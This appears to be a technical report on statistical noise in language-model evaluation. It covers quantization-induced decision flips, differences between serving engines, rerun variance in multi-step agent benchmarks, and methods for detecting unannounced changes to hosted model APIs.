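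The 8-bit builds are closer to the noise. Of 32 comparisons between an 8-bit build and another source, 29 gave intervals that exclude zero. The three exceptions all involve Q8_0, and two of them compare it with the restart of an NVFP4 build, which uses a different format and engine. llama.cpp's own restarts are a more relevant comparison. They reproduced all 2,400 results bit for bit on both models, so restart noise is unlikely to explain Q8_0's 21 and 25 flips.

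The disagreement identity gives an estimate of drift. On the 9B model, the 16-bit and NVFP4 builds disagree on 139 decisions. Two starts of the 16-bit build disagree on none, and two starts of the NVFP4 build disagree on 20. Subtracting the average of 10 leaves an excess of 129. For FP8, the same subtraction leaves 48.5 of 51 disagreements. These estimates are approximate because each noise figure comes from a single pair of starts.

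Blagojevich and Sunderland wrote down five predictions before they analysed any quantization result, and two failed. They expected FP8 to flip no more decisions than a restart of the 16-bit build, but on the 9B model FP8 flipped 51 and the restart flipped none. They also expected a change of engine to flip at least as many decisions as 8-bit quantization, but the engine changes flipped six and eight, fewer than either 8-bit build. Both predictions failed again on the 27B model, although the difference there between the llama.cpp engine change (16 flips) and Q8_0 (25) was not clear.

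### The restart floor and its limits

vLLM's noise floor varies with the model and its quantization. On the 9B model, a restart flipped more decisions at lower bit widths, but on the 27B model, the FP8 build had the least noise of the three. A team therefore cannot assume that noise measured on its 16-bit build also applies to its quantized build.

One restart may not be enough to measure the noise either. Blagojevich and Sunderland started the 27B model's NVFP4 build a third time. The second and third starts disagreed on four decisions, and the first disagreed with each of them on 22. Comparing only the second and third would have underestimated the noise more than fivefold. The first start is known to have differed in two ways. It compiled its program from scratch instead of loading a saved copy, and it processed the full task files instead of the 200-question subsets. Some of the 22 flips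 may therefore come from different running conditions, but the cause is still unknown. A vLLM bug report suggests another possible explanation, describing a server that picks a kernel setting by timing the alternatives when it starts. If that left only two possible states, the third start would have matched one of the first two, but its outputs differed from both on 12% of the questions.

The total effect of quantization was much steadier. The three NVFP4 starts flipped 137, 139 and 137 decisions relative to the 16-bit model on transformers. Restarts changed which near-ties flipped but hardly changed how many. One run of each build therefore gives a fair estimate of the total here, but some of the decisions flipped in that run would not flip on another start.

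Flips from different sources can partly cancel. On the 9B model, moving from transformers to vLLM flipped eight decisions, and then quantizing to FP8 flipped 51, but the two changes together flipped only 47, so quantization must have returned at least four of the eight engine flips to their original option. A comparison that changes the engine and the weights together can therefore understate or overstate the effect of quantization.

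All these figures come from one device and two models of the same family. The vLLM runs had 16 requests in progress at once, so the restart rows also include differences in how the server batched them. The batch-size row reflects both a new batch size and a rerun. The bootstrap resampled decisions, not server starts, so its intervals leave out any variation between starts. That matters little for the 4-bit builds, whose effects are several times larger than those of any restart measured, but several more starts would make the 8-bit results more reliable.

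### A net loss of six right answers

Blagojevich and Sunderland also ran every build on all 31,275 questions in the 12 tasks and compared each answer with the correct one. For the 27B model:

| Build | Flips | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 264 | 126 | 104 | 34 | −22 |
| FP8 | 520 | 241 | 208 | 71 | −33 |
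| Q4_K_M | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | 134 | −6 |
| NVFP4 | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | 180 | −202 |

The Q4_K_M build gave six fewer right answers overall, a change in accuracy of −0.02 points with an interval from −0.20 to +0.16. But it changed 1,000 decisions and made 436 of them worse. By accuracy alone, this 4-bit build looks slightly better than the 8-bit Q8_0 build, which gave 22 fewer right answers but changed about a quarter as many decisions.

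These counts use the transformers version as the baseline, so they include an engine change as well as quantization. Changing the engine alone flipped 155 or 156 of the 31,275 decisions. The 264 flips for Q8_0 are only 1.7 times as many, and some of them probably come from the engine change.

### Why flips gather at near-ties

The 16-bit version of the 9B model gave its preferred option a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions. Those questions accounted for all of the Q8_0 flips, 98% of the FP8 flips and 86% of the NVFP4 flips. NVFP4 still flipped 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the 16-bit version was at least 90% confident.

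Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, describe this pattern with a simple model. They studied reward models, which score answers so that a program can choose the better one. Let $m$ be the difference between two answers' scores in the 16-bit version. Quantization adds an error to this difference, which the model treats as a normal random variable with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The decision flips if the error is in the opposite direction to $m$ and larger than it. The probability is

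$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi(-z), \qquad z = \frac{|m|}{\sigma},$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Some values:

| Scaled margin $z$ | Probability of a flip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.13% |

If two answers score 3.0 and 2.0 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, then $z$ is 2 and the decision has about a 1 in 44 chance of flipping. That chance applies across different comparisons, because the quantization error is essentially fixed for a given set of weights and repeating a case does not produce a new error. This report therefore classes the error as drift, although Shewale and colleagues call it noise.

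Across 30 combinations of reward model and 4-bit quantizer, between 88.9% and 100% of the flips had a scaled margin below 2. Scaled margins also help explain why small models are more fragile. In one family under the same quantizer, 24.9% of comparisons had a scaled margin below 2 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, compared with 7.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

The formula is less reliable as a forecast. It predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations, and in one held-out test it predicted 7.3% when the observed rate was 3.8%. It predicted too few flips for some generative judges, which are language models that state which answer is better. One of them flipped 37.6% of its decisions when the formula predicted 23.6%. These judges flipped decisions with scaled margins of 3 to 5, where a normally distributed error would almost never be large enough to cause a flip.

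The formula also does not predict whether flips are harmful. In a test with persuasive wrong answers, the same 4-bit format made one family of reward models easier to fool (73 harmful flips and 35 helpful ones) and another harder to fool (13 harmful and 41 helpful).

A team that can measure the flip rate directly should do so. With 200 calibration problems, the formula's prediction of the flip rate on other problems from the same benchmark was off by 2.35 points on average, while simply using the rate measured on the calibration set was off by only 0.99. The formula did better when Shewale and colleagues moved from that benchmark to the test with persuasive wrong answers, because it took account of the new margins. There it was off by 0.59 points, and the measured rate was off by 3.40. An ordinary logistic curve fitted to the margins did about as well as the formula, so the benefit comes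 from using margins rather than from the specific formula. Margins are also a good guide to which cases need extra repeats.

*Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) gives a rule that needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed. If the leading option's margin over the runner-up is greater than the sum of the absolute changes in all the options' probabilities, the decision cannot have changed. An option that leads by 0.60 to 0.30, for example, stays ahead if the changes sum to less than 0.30. Even if the whole change were a shift from the leader to the runner-up, less than 0.15 would move, so the leader would stay above 0.45 and the runner-up below it. The rule covers only the decision, and the probabilities can still change a lot.

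### Larger effects in other experiments

Kasa and colleagues trained 180 text classifiers and varied their serving conditions. Exact repeats gave bit-identical logits. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size flipped no label in 226,104 comparisons. In the 16-bit format BF16, the same kind of change moved one prediction's probabilities by 56.7 percentage points, and label changes were concentrated among near-ties.

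Their largest effect under a fixed deployment came from padding, the blank tokens that make all texts in a batch the same length. The classifiers based on GPT-2 padded on the left, which pushed the real tokens to later positions and changed about one in five labels. The classifiers based on BERT padded on the right, and none of their labels changed. Left padding changed the input to the GPT-2 models even though the text was the same, so the effect is not rounding noise and could flip even confident decisions. The effect also depends on how a model encodes position, and a newer model with left padding changed no labels. These are classifiers on simple test software, so the size of the effect on vLLM or llama.cpp is unknown.

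*How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (Lu and Ni, 2026) compares quantization with an engine's noise in generated text. It uses KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero when the two are identical. On Qwen3-8B in vLLM, deliberately changing the order of additions, for example by selecting other kernels or splitting the work over several GPUs, produced a divergence of 0.17 to 0.22 per sequence. Reruns with the same kernels were bit-identical. Quantizing the model to four bits produced a divergence of 29.7, over a hundred times as much.

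The closest available comparison for eight bits comes from another model, Mistral 7B, where one 8-bit format gave 0.127 and another 0.473. These quantization figures cover sequences of 256 tokens, while the noise floor covers samples of 768. The smaller 8-bit effect is about twice the floor per token, if all 768 tokens count, but below the floor without adjusting for length. The 4-bit effect is far above the noise by either measure, which agrees with the flip counts.

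Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) report much larger engine effects in *The Silent Hyperparameter*. They ran five models with greedy decoding, 16-bit weights and a batch size of one on transformers and five other engines. A 7B reasoning model scored 78.47% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K with transformers but 61.87% with Ollama, a program for running models locally. More than a quarter of its answers differed between the two. On each engine, accuracy was identical across all 12 runs, so repeats on one engine would not have revealed the difference.

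Most of that gap came from hidden settings. Ollama added an extra start-of-text token to the prompt and applied a penalty for repeated words. Removing the token raised accuracy by 7.35 points, and turning off the penalty raised it by 11.67. These gains add up to more than the 16.60-point gap, so the two effects probably overlap. A model whose prompt template uses no start-of-text token varied by only 0.38 points across all the engines on the same benchmark.

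Smaller differences remained after Pape and colleagues accounted for such settings. Turning off the reuse of stored prompt calculations changed the reasoning model's score on GPQA, a science benchmark, by 3.54 points on one engine, a net change of seven questions out of 198. In a long answer, a small rounding difference has many chances to change a token and everything after it, whereas the Clef models make each decision in a single step. This probably explains part of the difference from the 6 to 16 engine flips on the Clef models. The choice of engine also changed the reasoning model's vulnerability to jailbreak prompts by 8.9 points.

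A team that tested a 16-bit model on transformers and its 4-bit build on Ollama could have blamed quantization for a loss of ten points or more that was actually caused by an extra token and a penalty. Logging the request would not have exposed the token, because Ollama added it after the request arrived, so the hashes would have matched. The number of prompt tokens the engine processed is a better check.

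### Isolating the weights

To measure the effect of quantization alone, a team should run the 16-bit and quantized builds on the same engine with the same concurrency, record which kernels ran, and start each build several times in alternating order. Since each start counts as one observation, a permutation test needs at least four starts of each build to reach a *p*-value below 0.05.

The extra runs take little time when the decisions are short. At the average speeds that Blagojevich and Sunderland report for the 9B model on vLLM, 2,400 decisions take roughly eight minutes with the 16-bit build and 11 with the FP8 build. Running each build from five separate starts would take about an hour and a half, plus the time to load the model.

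The team should report flips between the builds separately from flips between restarts of the same build. Blagojevich and Sunderland treat flips between builds as a tradeoff for saving memory, and flips between restarts as a defect to fix. An operator may reasonably accept some changed decisions to run a 4-bit version of the 27B model in about 17 GB instead of 54, but changes after an ordinary restart bring no such benefit.

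## Comparing configurations of agents that take many steps

The Clef models made each decision in a single step, so a case fixed everything they read. An agent is a model that runs inside a program, often called a harness. The harness carries out the action the model chooses, such as clicking a link or running a command, and sends back the result, and the model then chooses its next action. A task can take dozens of these steps, and the case fixes only the starting state.

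### Why two runs of one task separate

Each action changes what the model reads next. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance at each step of choosing a different action than it did in an earlier run. Over 40 steps, the chance of at least one difference is $1 - 0.98^{40}$, or about 55%. After the first difference, the two runs have different inputs. Many of these differences are harmless because most tasks have more than one solution, so outcomes vary less than the actions that lead to them.

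Outcomes can vary even when the model is exactly repeatable. In *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable*, two small models on local machines reproduced all 133 replayed steps bit for bit. Yet when one of them repeated whole web tasks, about 6% of the outcomes changed, across only about 50 pairs of runs. These differences came from the environment, such as the state of the website, the time of day and the length of the login session.

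The test program has to restore databases, files, user accounts and the clock so that every run starts from the same state. It also has to restore the random-number streams, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp's snapshots missed. Without a reset, a comment that the agent posts under the old configuration is still there when the new configuration starts, so the new configuration always works on a fuller site. If the team cannot reset a site, it should at least alternate which configuration runs first.

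A hash of the first page or screen can confirm that the environment was reset, although some environments never match exactly. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, replayed recorded actions in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. One game drew random visual noise without a fixed seed, so their check allowed its images to differ on replay but still required the same game state, completed levels and available actions.

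### Testing one step on its own

A team can avoid this divergence by replaying a stored prefix, which is everything the model had received up to a chosen step. The program sends the same prefix many times under each configuration and compares the next actions. The web-agent experiments used a replay to test the effect of the identification numbers of page elements. The browser assigns new numbers each time the program reads the page, and some agents received them as part of the text. Shuffling only these numbers changed which element the agent chose on 12.5% of steps for a hosted model and 20.0% for a local one. Numbering the elements by their position on the page would remove this source of noise.

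Replaying a prefix can also reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose an agent reaches a decision about deleting files in 30% of its runs, and a new prompt raises the chance that it asks for permission there from 50% to 80%. The share of complete runs that include a request for permission then rises only from 15% to 24%. By the formula for a single case, detecting that rise takes about 300 complete runs of each configuration, while detecting the change at the decision takes 36 replays of that one step with each configuration.

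But the prefix comes from a run of the old configuration, and the new one might rarely reach the same situation. A different action at one step may also not change the final result. To measure this effect, the program has to restore the whole environment at that point and let each configuration continue to the end several times.

### Recording failures of the infrastructure

Long runs have more time to fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. Lehmann and Vahdati needed 2,130 attempts to obtain 2,025 game results. Of the 105 extra attempts, 49 failed because of the model provider, mostly through timeouts, and 11 failed a validation check. The other 45 stopped without a recorded reason.

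A program can resume an interrupted run from its saved record or restart it from the beginning. A restart draws new replies from the model, so it is a new repeat, and researchers should not use the scores to choose which attempt to keep. Lehmann and Vahdati found no sign in their records that anyone had done this, but 17 of their final results came from restarts.

Infrastructure failures can also affect one configuration more than the other. In this study, models wrote their own harnesses and revised them twice. Incomplete attempts or fresh starts affected 14 game results for the initial harnesses and 29 for the final ones. Removing the affected games from both the initial and final results lowered the average gain from 2.80 points to 2.56. Leaving out the seven harnesses with any affected game lowered it to 1.02, because all seven had improved. A team should report its result with and without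 the affected runs.

### More memory, fewer crashes and more solved tasks

It is not always clear whether the infrastructure caused a crash. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) gives an example from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents work in a computer terminal and each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic ran the tasks in containers, which are isolated environments on a shared server. The memory reserved for each container and the limit at which the server would shut it down were both equal to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run.

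Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit at all:

| Change in resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount to three times that | From 5.8% to 2.1% (*p* < 0.001) | Change within noise (*p* = 0.40) |
| Three times the amount to no limit | Down another 1.6 points, to 0.5% | Up almost 4 points |
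| Recommended amount to no limit | Down 5.3 points | Up 6 points (*p* < 0.01) |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mainly prevented crashes. This added little to the score because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times, the success rate rose by almost four points while the crash rate fell by only 1.6 points. Even if every prevented crash became a success, about two points of the rise must have come from runs that would otherwise have finished and failed.

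With more memory, agents could install large packages and run demanding tests. On one statistics task, some models started by installing a standard set of data-science packages, which used up the memory before they had written any code. Others wrote the calculations themselves and needed much less memory. A resource limit can therefore change which of two models looks better, even when both run under the same limit.

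The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each, and increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points. If the within-case variance were 0.1, the increase would be about 1.6 standard errors, so this result is less certain than the one on Terminal-Bench.

Anthropic recommends setting the shutdown limit above the reserved amount, but only as far as the score stays within noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests three times the recommended amount. With few enough runs, almost any limit would satisfy this rule, so an equivalence test would be a better basis for the choice.

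Terminal-Bench 4.0 has time, processor and memory limits chosen with this method. Its maintainers ran the tasks with spare resources, then chose limits that did not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. The maintainers also removed eight tasks and fixed 19. They report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or replies that exceed the output limit. The output limit still affects some models more than others. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes exceeded it, and used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

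Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions by what teams must do with old results. When the first number changes, teams must rerun their agents. When the second changes, they only need to regrade stored results, and when the third changes, old results remain valid. New tasks and new resource limits both change the first number, so a team cannot use a score from version 3.0 as the baseline for a run on 4.0.

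### Why rerun noise ranges from under 1% to 14%

Two measurements of noise at temperature 0, both from August 2026, differ widely. For the web agents, 12.1 to 14.3% of the 224 tasks changed outcome on a rerun, as mentioned earlier. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested three hosted models on 150 requests that called for tools, running each request ten times. Only 0.7 to 2.7% of the requests ever changed outcome.

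The gap shrinks when we compare total scores. The web agents' gains and losses largely cancelled, so their average success rate moved by 0.89 to 2.23 points between runs. If each of $d$ changed tasks is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the difference between two scores on $n$ tasks has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d}/n$. For the web agents, this formula gives 2.3 to 2.5 points. Chen and colleagues measured 0.28 to 1.1 points for tool calls.

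The rest of the gap reflects differences in the tasks. In the tool-calling test, the model received one request and a list of tools and replied once. A program compared the reply with the accepted answers without carrying out the call. There were no later steps for a small difference to affect, and no website that could change between runs.

The tool-calling requests were also rarely borderline for these models. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, always got 107 of the 150 right and always got 42 wrong, so only one varied. In the web experiments, an agent could solve some tasks with more than one way of presenting the page, and about half of those tasks changed outcome on a rerun, compared with 2.9% of the others. A benchmark can therefore look stable because most of its tasks are far too easy or far too hard for the agent. Chen and colleagues conclude that extra reruns add little for tool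 calls, but warn against applying this to agents whose errors arise over many steps.

They also tried four harmless changes to the wording, such as removing extra spaces or adding an instruction to use the tools. They report that the standard deviation between wordings was 11 to 58 times that between reruns. However, the figure for wordings describes differences between single results, while the figure for reruns describes differences between scores averaged over 150 requests, which vary much less. The appendix gives the rerun figure for single results too. Squaring the standard deviations gives the approximate share of results that differ:

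| Model | Two identical runs differ | Two wordings differ (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.4% |

On this scale, the standard deviation between wordings is about 4.5 times the standard deviation between reruns for the first model, equal to it for the second and 1.7 times as large for the third. Rewording still had a larger effect than rerunning on two of the models, but by far less than the published ratios suggest.

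Noise can also look like an improvement when a task counts as solved if any of several runs solves it. In the web experiments, a second run with the best alternative way of presenting the page added 2.0 to 7.1 points to the share of solved tasks. A second run with nothing changed added 4.9 to 7.6 points where it was measured. A team that combines runs from several configurations should compare the combined result with that of the same number of runs of one configuration.

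### Borrowing the baseline's noise

When agent runs are expensive, a team may repeat only its baseline and assume that the new configuration is equally noisy. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this for most of their tests in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*. They tried three ways to reduce the cost of coding agents: a code search tool, advice written by an agent and advice written by developers. Testing four agents on two benchmarks gave eight baselines and 24 comparisons. They ran each baseline three times but could afford to repeat only nine of the 24 treatment configurations, because running everything three times would have cost about $7,500.

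Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the three baseline runs. If the treatment is equally noisy, the difference between one treated run and the baseline average has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 1.15\,s.$$

Hu and colleagues call a change robust if it is at least 1.645 standard errors, or $1.90\,s$.

They checked the assumption of equal noise on the nine treatments they had run three times. Each treatment's standard deviation was 0.17 to 1.33 times the baseline's for the share of tasks solved and 0.28 to 2.39 times for cost. They regarded the 2.39 as an exception and used that treatment's own noise instead of the baseline's.

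Such ratios are very imprecise when each standard deviation comes from three runs. If the true noise is equal and the scores are normally distributed, 95% of the ratios will fall between 0.16 and 6.2. All nine treatments are within that range on both measures, including the exception. But a treatment that doubled the noise would have a ratio outside the range only about 10% of the time. The nine ratios are more informative together, with a geometric mean of about 0.7 for both measures and a rough 95% range from 0.3 to 1.5, so these treatments probably don't double the noise in general. Any one of the 15 treatments with a single run could still be much noisier than its baseline.

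A bigger problem is that the threshold is too low. The multiplier 1.645 is correct when the standard deviation is known, but an estimate from three runs has only two degrees of freedom. The *t* distribution then gives a multiplier of 2.92, which raises the threshold from $1.90\,s$ to about $3.4\,s$. At the lower threshold, a treatment with no effect has about a 24% chance of appearing to make a robust difference in either direction.

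The largest savings remain convincing under the corrected thresholds. Developer-written advice reduced one agent's cost by 41.7%, well above the corrected threshold of about 18%. With another agent on a different benchmark, the same advice reduced cost by 7.9%, which exceeds the original threshold of 5.1% but not the corrected one of 9.1%.

Pooling the noise from all eight baselines would give 16 degrees of freedom. The pooled noise in cost is 4.8%, which gives a single threshold of about 9.7%. Pooling is reasonable only if the relative noise is similar across agents and benchmarks.

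### What three pairs of runs can show

Lehmann and Vahdati faced the same problem with a larger budget. Their models built 27 harnesses and revised each one twice. The main comparison used 20 games that the models had received no feedback on, with scores from 0 to 100. They evaluated each version only once. The average gain was 2.80 points, with a 95% interval from −1.44 to 7.35.

To see how much one evaluation can vary, they ran an unchanged final harness ten times. Its scores ranged from 43.4 to 55.4, with a standard deviation of 3.99. The score in the main study had been 53.6, the second highest of the ten. They then chose three harnesses by their original results and ran the initial and final versions of each three more times:

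| Original result | Original change | Average of three new pairs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain | +33.2 | +30.8 | +10.0 to +51.7 |
| Large loss | −15.2 | −16.6 | −28.2 to −5.0 |
| Little change | −2.3 | −1.2 | −9.6 to +7.3 |

For the large gain, the three differences were 35.05, 36.25 and 21.15, with a standard deviation of 8.4. The interval extends $4.30 \times 8.4/\sqrt{3}$, or about 21 points, on either side of the average. The multiplier is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96 because three differences leave two degrees of freedom. With 1.96, the interval would run from 21 to 40 and make the estimate look much more precise than it is.

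These intervals support the direction of the two large changes but leave their size uncertain. A gain of 10 points would have very different practical consequences from a gain of 50. The interval for the loss ends at −4.99, just short of the five points that Lehmann and Vahdati treat as important. All six evaluations of that harness ran at the same time, so they don't show how the result would vary between time windows.

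The harness that showed little change could still have become several points better or worse. Even the 90% interval that an equivalence test would use runs from about −6.9 to +4.6 points, so the data do not establish that the change was smaller than five points.

If both versions have a standard deviation of 3.99 and vary independently, a test with three pairs has an 80% chance of detecting a true change of about 18 points. With five pairs, it has the same chance of detecting a change of about 9.5 points, and with ten pairs, about 5.6. Going from three pairs to five helps much more than averaging over the extra runs would by itself, because the *t* multiplier also falls from 4.30 to 2.78.

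Analyzing the games individually can extract more information from the same runs. Repeating each of the 20 games three times under each version provides 80 degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. With a standard deviation of 3.99 per evaluation, the expected interval for those 20 games would extend about 6.5 points on either side instead of 14. This works only if nothing shifts all the games together, as a change in the provider's service could.

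Three pairs for all 27 harnesses would have cost about $28,000, compared with about $18,000 for the main study. Repeats would also have made the estimate of the average gain only slightly more precise if the other harnesses were about as noisy as the one tested ten times, because most of the uncertainty came from differences between harnesses.

Some configurations come from a process that itself varies between runs. In *AutoOnboarder* (Arora and Liu, 2026), a coding agent adapted a browser agent that fills in medical insurance forms. Three evaluations of one adapted agent scored 0.323, 0.340 and 0.326 on a scale from 0 to 1, although 24 of the 180 cases changed outcome. Repeating the adaptation from the same examples produced agents that scored 0.323, 0.501 and 0.199. The standard deviation was 0.009 between evaluations of one agent and 0.152 between adaptations. Three evaluations give a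 fair estimate of that agent's score, but a claim about the adaptation method requires repeating the adaptation.

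## Watching a hosted model for unannounced changes

Unlike a team comparing two prompts or two quantized builds, customers of a hosted model often don't know when the configuration has changed. The provider can alter the weights, the hidden instructions or the servers without changing the model's public name. Customers want to know whether the service still behaves as it did when they tested it.

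### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) is the best-known early attempt to measure such changes. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same prompts. In the result that drew the most attention, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying 500 prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

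Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable, but *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that all 500 test numbers were prime. It reports that, when given 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". On a list of primes, that switch takes a model from nearly all right to nearly all wrong, whether or not it can do the arithmetic. The essay distinguishes capability (what a model can do under some prompt) from behaviour (what it does under a particular prompt), and finds evidence of a change only in behaviour.

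Chen and colleagues later tested 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The March version wasn't answering "prime" every time, since that would have scored 50%. The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. The critics removed numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 82% of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5.

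Even the revised result does not show a lost ability. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to four, so the June version had stopped writing out the steps. With a prompt that did not ask for steps, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as returned fell from 52% to 10%, but with the extra text around the code removed, it rose from 52% to 70%. The change would still have broken a customer's software if it ran each reply directly, and the essay accepts that changes in behaviour can do this kind of damage.

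In the same work's opinion survey, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June, while two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% and two runs of the June version on 7.0%. Subtracting the average of the two noise rates leaves about 22 points, so noise cannot explain most of the difference. But OpenAI offered both dated versions at the same time, so anyone could rerun the old one. After an unannounced change, the old configuration is usually no longer available to rerun.

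### Collecting a baseline in advance

Customers therefore have to collect their baseline before they know whether they will need it:

1. Choose a fixed set of cases and fix every parameter in the request.
2. Repeat the cases in several windows, at different hours and on different days, and store the raw replies.
3. Send later batches of the same cases on the same schedule.
4. Compare each new batch with the baseline, using a two-sample test that treats whole windows as the units.

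A test that ranks one new window against the baseline windows needs at least 19 baseline windows to give a *p*-value of 0.05 or less. With 19, the new window has a one in 20 chance of being the most unusual even if nothing has changed.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor. Every few hours, the monitor requests 800 replies of a few tokens each, converts them to embeddings and compares them with a baseline batch using a permutation test. In controlled trials with hourly batches, it detected changes of model, serving software and weight precision in the first batch after the change. It needed 18 batches to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

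In November 2025, Stability Monitor tracked several providers of the same open model, Kimi K2. It found no change at Moonshot, which developed the model, but raised an alarm on nearly every batch from DeepInfra. DeepInfra may have changed its service constantly, but a service that merely varies from window to window would produce the same alarms, because Stability Monitor takes each baseline from a single batch and replaces it after every alarm. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that a change can be hard to distinguish from constant instability. A baseline from many windows would help because it would show how much they differ from one another.

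### Model Equality Testing: comparing samples of text

Customers who can see only the text of the replies can use a method from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. It compares a service with a reference sample, which can come from the same service at an earlier date or from a copy of the model that the customer runs. The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect about ten replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts from both sources, at temperature 1.
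2. For every pair of replies to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same character.
3. Average these counts within the reference sample ($\bar k_{AA}$), within the new sample ($\bar k_{BB}$) and between the two ($\bar k_{AB}$).
4. Calculate $\bar k_{AA} + \bar k_{BB} - 2\bar k_{AB}$, and shuffle the replies between the samples to obtain a *p*-value.

The quantity in step 4 is twice the excess disagreement from the identity for yes-or-no outcomes, with matching characters in place of matching decisions.

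In simulations that matched tokens instead of characters, the test detected quantized models and models with hidden watermarks in their text with a median power of 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints, each one provider's service for one Llama model, in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11 as different from the weights that Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers, whose endpoints all passed. According to the paper, nobody shared the work with the company before publication.)

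An endpoint that passes may still have changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to companies that resell access to models, and warns that a pass does not prove faithful service, since the test covers only the sampled prompts.

### Log-probability tracking: reading the probabilities directly

Some services return the logarithms of the most likely tokens' probabilities along with each reply. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these numbers in place of text:

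1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log-probabilities of the top tokens.
2. Repeat this, for example ten times in each period.
3. Average each token's log-probability over each period. If a token is missing from a reply's list, use the lowest value on that list.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for every token, and average these differences over the tokens.
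5. Shuffle the readings between the periods to obtain a *p*-value.

The method is sensitive because it reads log-probabilities directly, which avoids the randomness of sampling. Suppose a token's probability falls from 0.70 to 0.69. Detecting this from sampled replies takes about 33,000 runs in each period, by the formula for a single case. The same change lowers the log-probability by 0.014. If serving noise gives the readings a standard deviation of 0.01, about eight readings in each period are enough to detect it.

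Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, in which the weights were updated once using one example. An update by LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, was much harder to detect because it changed the model far less.

The main limitation is that only 23% of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Checking only the first token also can't detect every change. For example, if a provider made the model stop sooner, the first token's probabilities might stay the same.

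In live use, Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They compared adjacent blocks of 24 readings, which balances out any daily pattern. They reported a change only if the difference exceeded its recent average by 12 standard deviations and passed a fixed minimum, which gave 37 suspected changes. They asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to share details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly.

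### Token-efficient change detection: using near-ties

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, recover much of this sensitivity from text alone by choosing inputs for which two tokens nearly tie. If the first token's logit leads by $\Delta$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/T}}.$$

A small change $\delta$ in the lead moves $p$ by about $\delta\,p(1-p)/T$, while one sampled reply has variance $p(1-p)$. The squared ratio of signal to noise for one reply is therefore

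$$\frac{\delta^2\,p(1-p)}{T^2}.$$

At an exact tie, $p(1-p)$ is always 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature falls. Away from a tie, $p(1-p)$ shrinks faster than $1/T^2$ grows, and the ratio goes to zero. Here is what a shift of 0.05 in the lead does:

| Lead of the first token | Probability at $T=1$ | Probability at $T=0.1$ | Probability at $T=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 0.05 | 50% to 51.2% | 50% to 62.2% | 50% to 99.3% |
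| From 1 to 0.95 | 73.1% to 72.1% | 99.995% to 99.993% | 100% both times |

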